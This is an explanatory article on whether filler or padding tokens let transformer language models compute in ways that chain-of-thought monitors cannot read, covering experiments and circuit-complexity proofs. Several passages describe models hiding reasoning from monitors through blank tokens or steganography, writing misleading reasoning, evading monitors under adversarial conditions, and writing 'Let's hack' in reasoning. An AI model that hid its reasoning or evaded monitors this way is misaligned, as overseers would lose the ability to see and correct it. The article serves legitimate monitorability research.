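# Can extra tokens give language models hidden computation that monitors cannot read?

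## How extra tokens add computation, and what a monitor reads

A filler token is a piece of text, such as a dot or the next number in a count, that stands between a question and a language model's answer and carries no information about the question. A model does a fixed amount of computation for every token it processes, so a hundred dots add a hundred portions of computation before the answer. Several recent models solve some arithmetic problems more accurately with the dots than without them. This matters mainly for oversight, because AI developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text it writes before it answers. If a model can use the dots to reason, some of its reasoning does not appear in that text.

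### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers, and DeepSeek V3, a large open Chinese model, has about 60. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds the result of its computation back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token. One run through the layers is called a forward pass.

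Part of each layer works on one position at a time. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. At each position, attention computes a query, a key that works as a label, and a value that holds the content to be passed on. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j sets a weight Aᵢⱼ. Attention then transforms the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. The causal mask sets Aᵢⱼ to zero whenever j comes after i, so no position can read from a later one. New tokens therefore never change what the model computed at older positions, and the software can store the old keys and values in a KV cache for reuse.

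Attention lets later positions use what the model computed at earlier ones, but only at the same layer. Layer 30 at one position reads keys and values computed from what entered layer 30 at earlier positions, so it can't use what the model had worked out there by layer 50. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token as new input. This limits how much information can pass. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), DeepSeek V3 keeps a vector of about 7,000 numbers at each position and layer, but it chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 129,000, so a single token can hold at most about 17 bits.

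### One question under three conditions

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can answer a question: immediately, after filler tokens, or after a chain of thought. In a small problem of a kind that Brauer and colleagues used, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the task is to find 3da − 79. The steps give 102, 81, 243 and finally 164, and each number depends on the one before.

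In the immediate-answer (no-CoT) condition, the model must give 164 right after the question, so it has to do all four steps in one pass through its layers.

In the filler condition, 25 dots might follow the question. At each dot, the model runs every layer, can attend to the question and the earlier dots, and stores keys and values in the cache. When it produces the answer, it can use those keys and values as well as the question's.

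With a chain of thought, the model writes "2 × 51 = 102" and then takes the 102 as input, so the next step can start again from the first layer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing down the working of a hard maths problem.

Brauer and colleagues examined where the intermediate numbers in such problems appear inside DeepSeek V3. They used the logit lens, which converts an activation inside the model into the vocabulary words it is closest to predicting, and aggregated 500 examples per condition. With no filler, the numbers appeared one after another up the layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order up the layers, but across many positions. With written reasoning, each number appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The comparison is visual and covers a single task, so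 it illustrates the difference between the conditions but does not prove that the model runs a different algorithm in each.

### Width and depth

A small count makes the difference exact. Suppose that a model has L layers and a question has n tokens. An immediate answer involves n × L layer computations, counting one for each layer at each position. Adding m fixed filler tokens raises the total to (n + m) × L. The longest chain of dependent steps stays at L, however, because every move from one position to another also uses up a layer. If the model instead writes T tokens of its own and feeds each one back in, the chain can run up the whole stack, down through a token and up again, about T × L steps in all. With 60 layers, a question of 20 tokens and 100 extra tokens, the figures are these:

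| Condition | Layer computations | Longest chain before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 1,200 | 60 |
| 100 filler tokens | 7,200 | 60 |
| 100 written tokens | 7,200 | 6,060 |

Filler adds width, the amount a model can compute in parallel, while written reasoning can also add depth, the number of steps it can do in sequence. Width can sometimes make up for a lack of depth, because a step that takes several layers at one position may take fewer when many positions share the work. In tests by Brauer and colleagues, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on step-by-step problems like the one above from 31 to 61 percent. The four steps in such a problem fit comfortably into 60 layers, but no amount of filler would be enough for a problem with thousands of unavoidable steps.

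Treating each layer as one step is a simplification. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) break layers down into elementary operations. By their count, the longest chain of operations a model can run between readable tokens grows with the number of layers but only logarithmically with the number of tokens. The count also assumes that the model runs each layer once per token. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, which means running the same layers several times before producing a token, and this would multiply L. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

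The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so whatever the model computes at dots placed before the question is the same for every question. An explanation on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore concludes that filler at the start of a prompt should not improve performance. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested both placements on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with the repeated word "pause" as filler. Filler placed after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points on four-digit multiplication and 6.7 on multi-step arithmetic. Filler placed before the question changed accuracy by +1.6 and −1.6 points respectively, which they count as no benefit. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from filler placed first.

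### Semantic and computational use

In the worked problem, the written token "102" helps because the next step needs that number. This is semantic use, in which the token's content passes an intermediate result to later steps. But the token also occupies a position, and the model runs its layers at that position whatever the token is. When a token helps only through this extra processing, the use is computational. An ordinary chain of thought may well involve both uses at once.

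To separate them, an experimenter can replace the tokens with others fixed before anyone has seen the question, and check whether the benefit remains. Baherwani and colleagues define filler this way, as a sequence that is identical for every question and so cannot carry information about any particular one. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) similarly treats padding, the theorists' name for blank filler, as a chain of thought in which every token is a blank symbol. Since the whole sequence is known beforehand, the model can process it in parallel, whereas it has to write a real chain of thought one token at a time. Pfau and colleagues note that filler therefore cannot replace tokens when a later one depends on a result that the model found while writing an earlier one.

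Neither outcome of the test is conclusive. If accuracy falls back to the immediate-answer level, the model may have needed the content of the tokens, or it may never have learned to use blank positions. If the benefit survives, the content was unnecessary, but the model may not have been working on the question at those positions. Baherwani and colleagues found a case where the benefit remained even though the filler positions had no access to the question. The open model Qwen3-235B, given no worked examples, got 57.3 percent of multiplication problems right without filler and 60.9 percent with a count as filler. When the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier tokens, accuracy was still 60.7 percent. Extra tokens also shift positions, redistribute attention and may act as a cue about what sort of answer should follow. Evidence for hidden computation therefore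 requires further experiments that rule out these effects.

A model could carry intermediate results forward in the wording of sentences that look like harmless commentary, a practice called steganography. This would be disguised semantic use, because the tokens would vary with the problem and replacing them with fixed ones would destroy the benefit. A reader with the key could also decode them, which is impossible with a row of dots. In material on the safety of its Astra models, OpenAI reported no evidence of steganographic reasoning, but it found that the models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers instructed them to.

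### What a CoT monitor has to work with

A CoT monitor is a person or program that reads a model's written reasoning, usually along with the prompt and the model's actions, and flags signs of misbehaviour. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. These monitors can catch misbehaviour because models have often written down their intentions. Korbak and colleagues cite reasoning that contains phrases such as "Let's hack". Monitorability is roughly how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes it as a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

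Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful to a monitor. Some tasks need more dependent steps than one forward pass allows, so the model must write out its reasoning even if it otherwise tends not to. On easier tasks, the monitor relies on the model's tendency to reason in writing, which training could change. Korbak and colleagues also caution that even when writing is necessary, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

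*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways monitoring can fail. The text may lack the information needed to predict the model's behaviour. It may contain that information in a form that nobody can easily understand, as with coded text. Or the text may be clear and the monitor may still get it wrong. Filler is the extreme case of missing information. Even a very capable reader who has seen the question learns nothing more from a hundred prescribed dots, which is why both Pfau and colleagues and Brauer and colleagues call filler a limit case.

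A monitor can easily spot plain filler, such as a row of dots, and a developer can forbid it. Pfau and colleagues raise the worse possibility that a model writes fluent reasoning about one thing while using the same token positions to compute something else. The written reasoning would then mislead a monitor.

### Who writes the filler

In most experiments, researchers put the filler in the model's input, which is called prefilling. The model processes the filler tokens in parallel and then answers. A deployed model that used filler on its own would have to generate it token by token, and those tokens could vary. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to produce a count before answering, the models wrote out explicit reasoning in roughly 60 and 90 percent of cases, respectively. Excluding those cases skews the sample towards easy problems. Opus 4.5 scored 67 percent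 on the remaining arithmetic problems, compared with 57 to 58 percent when the researchers also prefilled the start of the answer, which left no room for written reasoning.

With that control in place, self-generated filler improves accuracy. Opus 4.5 got 82.0 percent of the multiplication problems right after generating its own "pause" tokens, 80.7 percent after prefilled ones and 71.8 percent with none. A generated count adds width but no depth, even though the model feeds every number back in, because 37 follows 36 whatever the question was and so carries no intermediate result forward. The length of the count is a partial exception, since a model that can choose where to stop could make the stopping point depend on the problem.

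### The parts of the question

Whether extra tokens let a model hide reasoning from a monitor depends on several things, and no single kind of evidence covers them all. Proofs can show what a transformer could compute over blank tokens in principle, which is limited to a class of highly parallel problems called TC0. A model must also be able to learn to use the tokens this way. Pfau and colleagues needed specially designed training data to teach small transformers to do so on 3SUM, a search for three inputs that sum to zero. Released models may or may not have learned the skill from ordinary training. If they have, the gain could be too small to support the extended planning that Korbak and colleagues expect most severe harms to require. Monitors may also be able to read computation that never appears in the text by other means, especially from the model's activations.

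## Proofs about what padding tokens add

The proofs about blank tokens compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain that researchers make this comparison because a transformer's fixed stack of layers resembles a circuit of limited depth. The proofs concern expressivity, meaning what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights.

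### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit takes a string of n bits and passes it through gates. A NOT gate flips one bit, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a three-bit string contains two 1s in a row. One AND gate checks bits 1 and 2, another checks bits 2 and 3, and an OR gate combines the results. This circuit has three gates and a depth of two. A string of n bits needs n gates, but the depth is still two.

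AC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows, whose number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial such as n² or n³, and whose AND and OR gates can each have any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Replacing majority gates with threshold gates, which compare the number of 1s with a chosen number, gives the same class.

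A circuit with threshold gates can count. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) describes one that computes parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. For a string of length n, the first layer has n gates, and gate k outputs 1 if the string has at least k ones. The final gate adds these outputs with alternating signs. For the string 1011, the first three gates output 1 and the fourth outputs 0, so the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, which means odd. If the string had only two 1s, the sum would be 0, which means even. No AC0 circuit can compute parity or majority, so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. Multiplication and division are also in TC0, so a model confined to TC0 could still do a lot of arithmetic.

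TC0 in turn lies within P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe P is much larger, but nobody has proved that the two differ.

A condition called uniformity matters later. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every input length takes a family of circuits, one per length. If the circuits in a family could be completely unrelated, they could have built-in answers that no computer can work out. For example, circuit number N could output whether the Nth computer program ever halts. Theorists usually exclude this by requiring uniformity, which means that one simple procedure must be able to build every circuit in the family.

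### How precision decides the class

Whether AC0 or TC0 applies to a transformer depends on its numeric precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. When attention spreads evenly over n positions, each position gets a weight of 1/n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, or about ten bits for 1,000 positions. Theorists therefore distinguish constant precision, where the number of bits is the same for any input length, from logarithmic precision, where it grows in proportion to log n.

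London and Kanade model constant precision with saturating arithmetic, where any number too large to store is held at the maximum. With three bits on each side of the binary point, a running total of 1s stops at 7.875. The total still shows whether any input is 1, which is enough to compute an OR gate, but 700 ones and 7,000 ones give the same total. At logarithmic precision, the model can store the full count and compare it with a threshold, which is enough to compute a majority gate. In line with this, Kolaitis and Sengupta list proofs that transformers with standard attention and no written reasoning stay within AC0 at constant precision and within TC0 at logarithmic precision.

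In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved that a padded transformer of fixed depth and constant precision cannot compute anything outside AC0, even if its vectors grow polynomially with the input length. Raising precision above logarithmic adds no power. At a fixed depth, precision alone determines which of the two classes the transformer reaches, as long as each position has enough bits to identify itself among the others.

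A real model has a fixed number of bits and a maximum input length, so neither class describes it exactly. London and Kanade think 32-bit numbers nearly always provide logarithmic precision at realistic lengths. They treat constant precision as a guide to heavily quantised models, which store numbers in 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer. If developers quantise only the weights and keep the activations precise, the model still has the power of TC0, as long as its layers can apply exact thresholds.

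### Why padding cannot leave TC0

Suppose a constant-depth circuit with at most nᶜ gates can simulate a given transformer on n tokens. If we append nᵏ padding tokens, with k at least 1, the transformer processes n + nᵏ tokens, which is at most 2nᵏ. The simulation then needs at most (2nᵏ)ᶜ = 2ᶜnᵏᶜ gates, and its depth is unchanged. For c = 3 and k = 2, the bound is 8n⁶. The number of gates remains polynomial in n because, as Pfau and colleagues note, a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial.

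The bound holds for any weights, so no training method can take a fixed-depth transformer past TC0 with polynomial padding alone. *Looped Transformers* (2026) restates this limit and notes that only extra depth, such as from looping, gets past it. A different architecture can also have a different limit. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), models that mix transformer and recurrent layers can, with padding, solve every problem in NC1, a class researchers think is larger than TC0.

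The TC0 upper limit does not show that padding helps, because unpadded transformers are in TC0 too.

### Early arguments that padding helps

In 2023, the researchers who first trained language models to benefit from pause tokens also published a theorem about these tokens. It covers tasks with L input tokens in which a model must carry out N separate operations, each on a pair of inputs, and then combine the results. For example, the task might be to take five numbers, add every possible pair (ten additions) and multiply the sums together.

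The theorem assumes that each vector can hold only one value along with its position, and that each position can perform only one pairwise operation per layer. A two-layer transformer with five input tokens can then do at most five additions in its first layer, leaving only one layer to combine the results. Five dummy tokens provide the additional positions needed. For N operations on L input tokens, N − L dummy tokens are enough, up to a limit K that depends on the number of parameters in the attention layer, because those parameters must specify which pair each position reads. K is normally much larger than L, so a short input leaves much of the layer's capacity unused. A multiple-choice question with 4 options and 6 pieces of evidence similarly requires 24 comparisons among 10 items.

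The result depends heavily on its assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge. A real residual stream holds thousands of numbers, so one position may be able to handle several operations at once. If each vector can hold more than one value, a deeper model can also spread the operations over about N/L layers instead of using extra tokens. The proof also assumes that every position can attend to every other one, but the causal mask in ordinary language models prevents positions from attending to later ones.

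Pfau and colleagues instead based their argument on quantifiers from logic. A quantifier is a phrase such as "there is a position i" or "for every position j", and quantifiers are nested when one falls within the scope of another. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether there is an i, a j and a k such that xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0, so it has three nested quantifiers. Checking every choice among n positions takes about n³ sums, but one layer of attention compares only the n² pairs of positions. They argued that nᵏ filler tokens would be enough for k nested quantifiers, because each token could stand for one choice of values for the k variables. They expected that a transformer answering immediately could not express such problems when the nesting is deep.

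Pfau and colleagues did not fully prove either claim. A filler token has to compute remainders from its own position number to determine which choice it represents, and they note that standard positional encodings, which mark each token's position, may not allow this in general. The claim about immediate answers is also hard to establish for realistic inputs. By one earlier calculation, which Pfau and colleagues consider far too generous, even a transformer with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM on as many as 10,000 inputs without filler. It was also unknown whether padded transformers could solve every problem in TC0, or even in AC0, until two papers answered the question in 2025.

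### Padding tokens as gates and wires

London and Kanade proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC0 at constant precision, and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision. "Exactly" means both that these transformers can't solve problems outside the class, which is the upper limit already described, and that for any circuit in the class, there is a padded transformer that computes the same function. London and Kanade call the added tokens pause tokens, but in the proofs they are blank.

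The construction gives each gate and each wire of the circuit its own padding token. These tokens are all the same blank symbol, and they do different work only because their positions differ. The positional encoding at a wire's position identifies the gate or input bit where the wire starts and the gate where it ends.

The circuit that looks for two adjacent 1s can serve as an example. Number the input bits 1 to 3, the two AND gates 4 and 5, and the OR gate 6. Each gate has two incoming wires, so the circuit has six wires and three gates, and the transformer needs nine padding tokens. It uses two of its layers for each layer of the circuit:

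1. Each wire token attends only to the token where its wire starts, and copies the value there. If the wire leads to an AND gate or a NOT gate, the token then flips the value.
2. Each gate token attends to all of its wire tokens and averages their values. An OR gate outputs 1 if the average is above zero. An AND gate outputs 1 if the average is exactly zero, since the wires carry flipped values and a zero average therefore means that none of the original inputs was 0.

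On the input 011, the wires into gate 4 copy 0 and 1 and flip them to 1 and 0. Their average is ½, so gate 4 outputs 0. The wires into gate 5 copy 1 and 1 and flip them to 0 and 0, so gate 5 outputs 1. Two layers later, the wires into gate 6 carry 0 and 1. Their average is again ½, but gate 6 is an OR gate, so it outputs 1. This is correct because 011 contains two adjacent 1s.

The whole computation takes four transformer layers. For a string of 1,000 bits, the same construction needs 3,997 padding tokens but still only four layers. It works with a causal mask because each gate's token comes after the tokens it has to attend to.

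For TC0, the position of each gate also stores a threshold. If a gate has m inputs and should output 1 when more than θ of them are 1, its encoding contains θ/m, and the token compares the average of its wires with that number. This comparison needs logarithmic precision, because at constant precision the model could not represent the average accurately enough when m is large.

London and Kanade also proved that padding cannot fully replace layers at constant precision. For any fixed number of layers, a transformer with some larger fixed number can solve more problems, even when both transformers can use any polynomial amount of padding.

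### Padding tokens as choices of variables

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal turned the quantifier argument into a theorem by proving that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomial padding recognise exactly uniform TC0. They use a single transformer, with one set of weights, for inputs of every length, whereas London and Kanade allow different weights and positional encodings for each length, as long as a simple procedure generates them.

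Merrill and Sabharwal start from formulas about strings. The variables in a formula stand for positions, and its basic statements are ones like "the symbol at position i is a" or "i is at most j". Formulas combine these with "and", "or" and quantifiers. Besides "there is" and "for every", the quantifiers include a paired majority quantifier, which is true when a statement holds for more than half of all ordered pairs of positions (i, j). A theorem from 1990 shows that formulas with this quantifier describe exactly the problems in uniform TC0, so a transformer that can evaluate any such formula can solve any problem in the class. Earlier attempts had trouble with a different version of the logic, which contains an operation that reads single binary digits of a position number. The paired majority quantifier makes that operation unnecessary.

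To evaluate a formula with k variables on a string of n symbols, the transformer gets nᵏ padding tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. It evaluates the formula from the inside out, one level of nesting per layer. At each layer, every padding token records whether that part of the formula is true under that token's assignment.

Take the string "abaa" and ask whether most ordered pairs of positions hold equal symbols. With two variables and four positions there are 4² = 16 padding tokens. The formula has five levels, counting the variables:

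1. Each token works out its own i and j by reading its position number in base 4. Token 6, counting from 0, is 12 in base 4. Its last digit, 2, gives the third position for i, and its first digit, 1, gives the second position for j.
2. Each token attends to positions i and j of the string and fetches the symbols there. Token 6 finds an a and a b.
3. Each token checks whether both symbols are a, and whether both are b.
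4. Each token combines the two checks with "or". The result is 1 if the symbols are equal and 0 if they are not. Token 6 gets 0.
5. The tokens attend evenly to all 16 results and compare the average with ½.

After the fourth level, the padding tokens hold these values:

| | j = 1 (a) | j = 2 (b) | j = 3 (a) | j = 4 (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 (a) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i = 2 (b) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
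| i = 3 (a) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i = 4 (a) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ten of the 16 pairs match. The average is 0.625, which is above ½, so the answer is yes.

The ordinary quantifiers work the same way with different thresholds. To check whether the letter b occurs in "abaa", the model needs one variable and four padding tokens. One of the four tokens detects a b, so the average is ¼. The threshold for "there is a b" is 1/(2n), which is ⅛ here, so ¼ passes. The threshold for "every symbol is b" is (2n − 1)/(2n), which is ⅞ here, so ¼ fails. If the formula has other variables, each token averages only over the tokens that have the same values for those variables.

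The five steps work only if every padding token can read every other one. A causal mask prevents this, so Merrill and Sabharwal add more padding, with one copy of the whole sequence for each layer. Each copy reads the results of the copy before it. For "abaa", the sequence has four symbols and 16 padding tokens, so five layers take five copies of 20 tokens, or 100 padding tokens.

This example illustrates the construction, but the problem can be solved without padding. In a string of a's and b's, most ordered pairs match unless the two letters are equally common. A single attention head can check whether the letter counts differ by averaging +1 for each a and −1 for each b over the string and testing whether the result is nonzero.

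### Where a strict gain is proved

The same doubt applies to the theorems, which prove that padded transformers can solve every problem in AC0 or TC0. Proving that padding adds power also requires showing that unpadded transformers can't solve some of those problems.

At constant precision, London and Kanade could show that padding lets transformers solve more problems. A circuit of some fixed polynomial size, say n¹⁰ for inputs of length n, can simulate an unpadded transformer whose vectors grow only logarithmically with the input. But for any exponent, AC0 contains problems that need a larger circuit. Unpadded transformers therefore can't solve every problem in AC0, while a padded transformer can have as many tokens as the larger circuit requires.

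This argument works only without the uniformity condition, when the weights and circuits for different input lengths may be unrelated. With uniformity, nobody has proved that AC0 contains problems that need ever larger circuits in this way. London and Kanade prove a weaker result for that case. With the number of layers fixed, they compare a transformer without padding to one with a quasi-polynomial number of padding tokens, which means 2 to the power (log n)ᶜ for some constant c. For an input of 1,024 tokens and c = 2, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ tokens, whereas n³ would be about a billion. No computer could process 10³⁰ tokens, so the proved gain for uniform models is far from practical.

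No one knows whether padding adds any power at logarithmic precision, which is closer to how most models run. A proof that it does would have to show that some problem in TC0 needs bigger circuits than those that simulate an unpadded transformer. Attention connects every pair of tokens, so those circuits already use on the order of n² wires for n tokens. The best lower bounds that London and Kanade cite for threshold circuits of depth d are n to the power 1 + 1/cᵈ wires, for some constant c greater than 1. That is always less than n² and gets closer to n as the depth grows.

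In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* still described super-polynomial lower bounds for TC0 as a central open problem. There has since been progress on AC0. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, from October 2026, reports that an OpenAI paper proved a larger size lower bound for depth-three circuits than anyone had in the previous four decades. The October paper also strengthens later results for every fixed depth of three or more. AC0 circuits have no majority gates, so these results do not change what is known about TC0.

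Svete and colleagues conjecture that padding does add power at both levels of precision. They conjecture that unpadded transformers of reasonable size can't solve some problems in AC0 or TC0 unless a single polynomial bound on circuit size is enough for the entire class, which would be very surprising. The size limit matters because Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers without written reasoning can capture all of AC0 or TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with the input. But developers fix the length of the vectors when they build a model, whereas anyone can add tokens later.

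### What the proofs assume

Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention called averaging hard attention. Each head attends only to the highest-scoring position, or averages equally over several if they tie. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. A very sharp softmax comes close to hard attention at any particular length, but the approximation breaks down on longer inputs. In 2026, Svete and colleagues proved that softmax attention can reproduce hard attention exactly at logarithmic precision if its sharpness can depend on input length. It is still unclear whether one softmax model with fixed settings could do this at every length.

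Both constructions also need exact information about positions. In Merrill and Sabharwal's, the model has to divide each padding token's position number and take remainders exactly, for inputs of any length. London and Kanade's positional encodings encode the circuit for one problem. A released model uses one general position scheme for all tasks, so it would have to learn any such circuit and store it in its weights.

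The proofs also use a lot of padding. For a formula with two variables about a 1,000-token question, the general method uses a million padding tokens, while a hundred dots are enough only for all pairs among ten positions. A cleverer method may need far fewer tokens for a given problem, and Svete and colleagues point out that existing constructions do not establish the minimum. It is therefore hard to tell from the theorems whether a few hundred dots should help a released model with arithmetic.

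London and Kanade think there is limited risk that a model will use blank tokens for deceptive reasoning, because such tokens help only with parallel problems and because the reasoning in training data is mostly step by step, so it would not teach a model to compute in parallel. They add that other researchers have recovered hidden content from a model's intermediate layers. Proofs support the restriction to parallel problems, if TC0 is smaller than P. What models learn from their training data is an empirical question, and London and Kanade say their theory does not cover learning.

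## Why step-by-step problems need more than padding

London and Kanade's construction gives each gate of a circuit its own blank token and uses two transformer layers for each layer of the circuit, so a circuit 1,000 layers deep takes 2,000 transformer layers. Adding blank tokens allows for a wider circuit but not a deeper one. Written tokens do help with depth, because the model chooses each one using its earlier results and then reads it as new input.

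### One written token per gate

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses one token per gate, but here the model writes the tokens itself. It works through the gates in an order that puts every gate after its inputs. At each step, the positional encoding identifies the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values from the question or from tokens the model has already written, the rest of the layer computes the gate, and the model writes the result as its next token. Suppose a circuit flips bit 1 and then feeds the result and bit 2 into an AND gate. On the input 01, the model writes 1 for the flipped bit and then 1 for the AND gate.

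Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and constant precision can use T written tokens to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute. After a value has passed through all the layers, the model writes it as a token and feeds it back into the first layer, which they describe as resetting its depth to zero. The same few layers can therefore compute every gate, however deep the circuit is.

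They also use this result to explain a 2022 experiment in which Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write only dots, as many as a written solution would have needed. The model did no better than when it answered immediately. The theory is consistent with that outcome but does not require it. Dots still add width, and DeepSeek V3 later did better with them on short arithmetic problems, so the 2022 model may not have learned to use them.

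Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. One, modular addition, is easy to do in parallel. The others were composing a list of permutations of five elements, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, and evaluating a circuit given as text. Researchers believe these three kinds of task are hard to parallelise.

A chain of thought gives a model more training signal as well as more steps, so the experiment used a control to separate the two effects. Some models learned to write the intermediate results and read them back. The control models learned to predict the same results at the input positions but could not read them back. On permutations, only the models with a chain of thought did well. Without one, accuracy was mostly around 20 percent, which is what guessing among five elements gives. With a chain of thought, even a one-layer model could do the repeated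 squaring. The control models had no blank tokens, so the experiment shows that feeding results back helps but doesn't compare it directly with padding.

### How power grows with the number of written tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that t written tokens are enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The whole tape would not fit into a token, so each token records only the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current symbol, the model adds up the past moves to find the machine's location, then attends to the most recent token that wrote there. The proof assumes idealised attention and a slightly non-standard form of normalisation.

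The number of tokens then determines what a transformer of fixed depth can compute on an input of length n:

| Written tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| About n | All regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

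A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check while it reads the input once. Parity is an example, with the two states "even" and "odd". The model can write the current state after each symbol, which takes about n tokens for an input of n symbols. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought has no length limit.

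A chain of only log n tokens adds so little because a parallel computation can try every possible chain. Suppose each token is 0 or 1 and the model writes ten of them. There are 1,024 possible chains, and a wide circuit can check them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. With log n tokens, the number of possible chains grows only polynomially with n, and the circuit's depth stays constant. Li and colleagues used this argument to prove that such short chains leave a transformer in AC0 at constant precision, and in TC0 at logarithmic precision with fixed-point numbers. The argument is about growth rates and isn't a practical way to replace short reasoning, because with a vocabulary of 129,000 tokens there are about two quadrillion possible chains of just three tokens.

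### What depends on unproved conjectures

The theorems show that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomial padding stays within TC0, and that a polynomial number of written tokens lets it solve every problem in P. The conclusion that written reasoning solves problems that padding cannot also depends on the assumption that TC0 differs from P. If the two classes were equal, some polynomial number of blank tokens would be enough for every problem in P.

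Claims that padding fails on particular problems need their own assumptions. Composing permutations of five elements is among the hardest problems in the class NC1, so padding fails on it only if TC0 differs from NC1. Similarly, padding fails at finding a route through a network of one-way links only if TC0 differs from the class NL. Complexity theorists widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either.

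At constant precision, the advantage of written reasoning over padding can be proved without relying on a conjecture. Padded transformers can then solve only problems in AC0, which does not include parity (deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s), whereas a model that writes down the running parity can compute it. But parity does not require a deep circuit, since a circuit that can count solves it in two layers. The proved advantage arises because constant-precision models cannot count, so it is not evidence that long chains of steps need written tokens.

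### Following eight pointers

Suppose a prompt lists nine letters, each with the letter it points to. A points to D, D to G, G to B, B to H, H to C, C to F, F to E, E to I, and I to itself. The task is to start at A and follow eight pointers.

With a chain of thought, the model writes D, G, B, H, C, F, E and I. Each token takes one lookup that depends on the token before it, so the model takes eight steps in sequence.

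A parallel method works on all nine letters at once. In each round, every letter finds the letter it currently points to and copies that letter's pointer. The length of each hop doubles from one to two, then to four and then to eight:

| Letter | At the start (1 hop) | Round 1 (2 hops) | Round 2 (4 hops) | Round 3 (8 hops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | G | H | I |
| D | G | B | C | I |
| G | B | H | F | I |
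| B | H | C | E | I |
| H | C | F | I | I |
| C | F | E | I | I |
| F | E | I | I | I |
| E | I | I | I | I |
| I | I | I | I | I |

After three rounds, A points to I, which is the answer. The method needed only three rounds, though it made 27 lookups instead of eight and the answer used only a few of them. Filler could help a model do this. The causal mask stops entries early in the list from reading later ones, but nine blank tokens per round, placed after the list, could each read the results of the previous round. So padding can reduce the number of rounds needed for a task that looks purely sequential.

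Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a similar task on strings of letters, where each letter points to the letter that came right after its previous occurrence. They proved that a transformer can follow k such pointers with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, which is five layers for eight pointers. They then trained models with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters. Models with four layers could follow up to four pointers, those with five layers up to eight, and those with six layers up to 16. Their attention patterns closely matched the intermediate lookups in the proof. A one-layer model needs at least k written tokens to follow k pointers, unless it is very wide.

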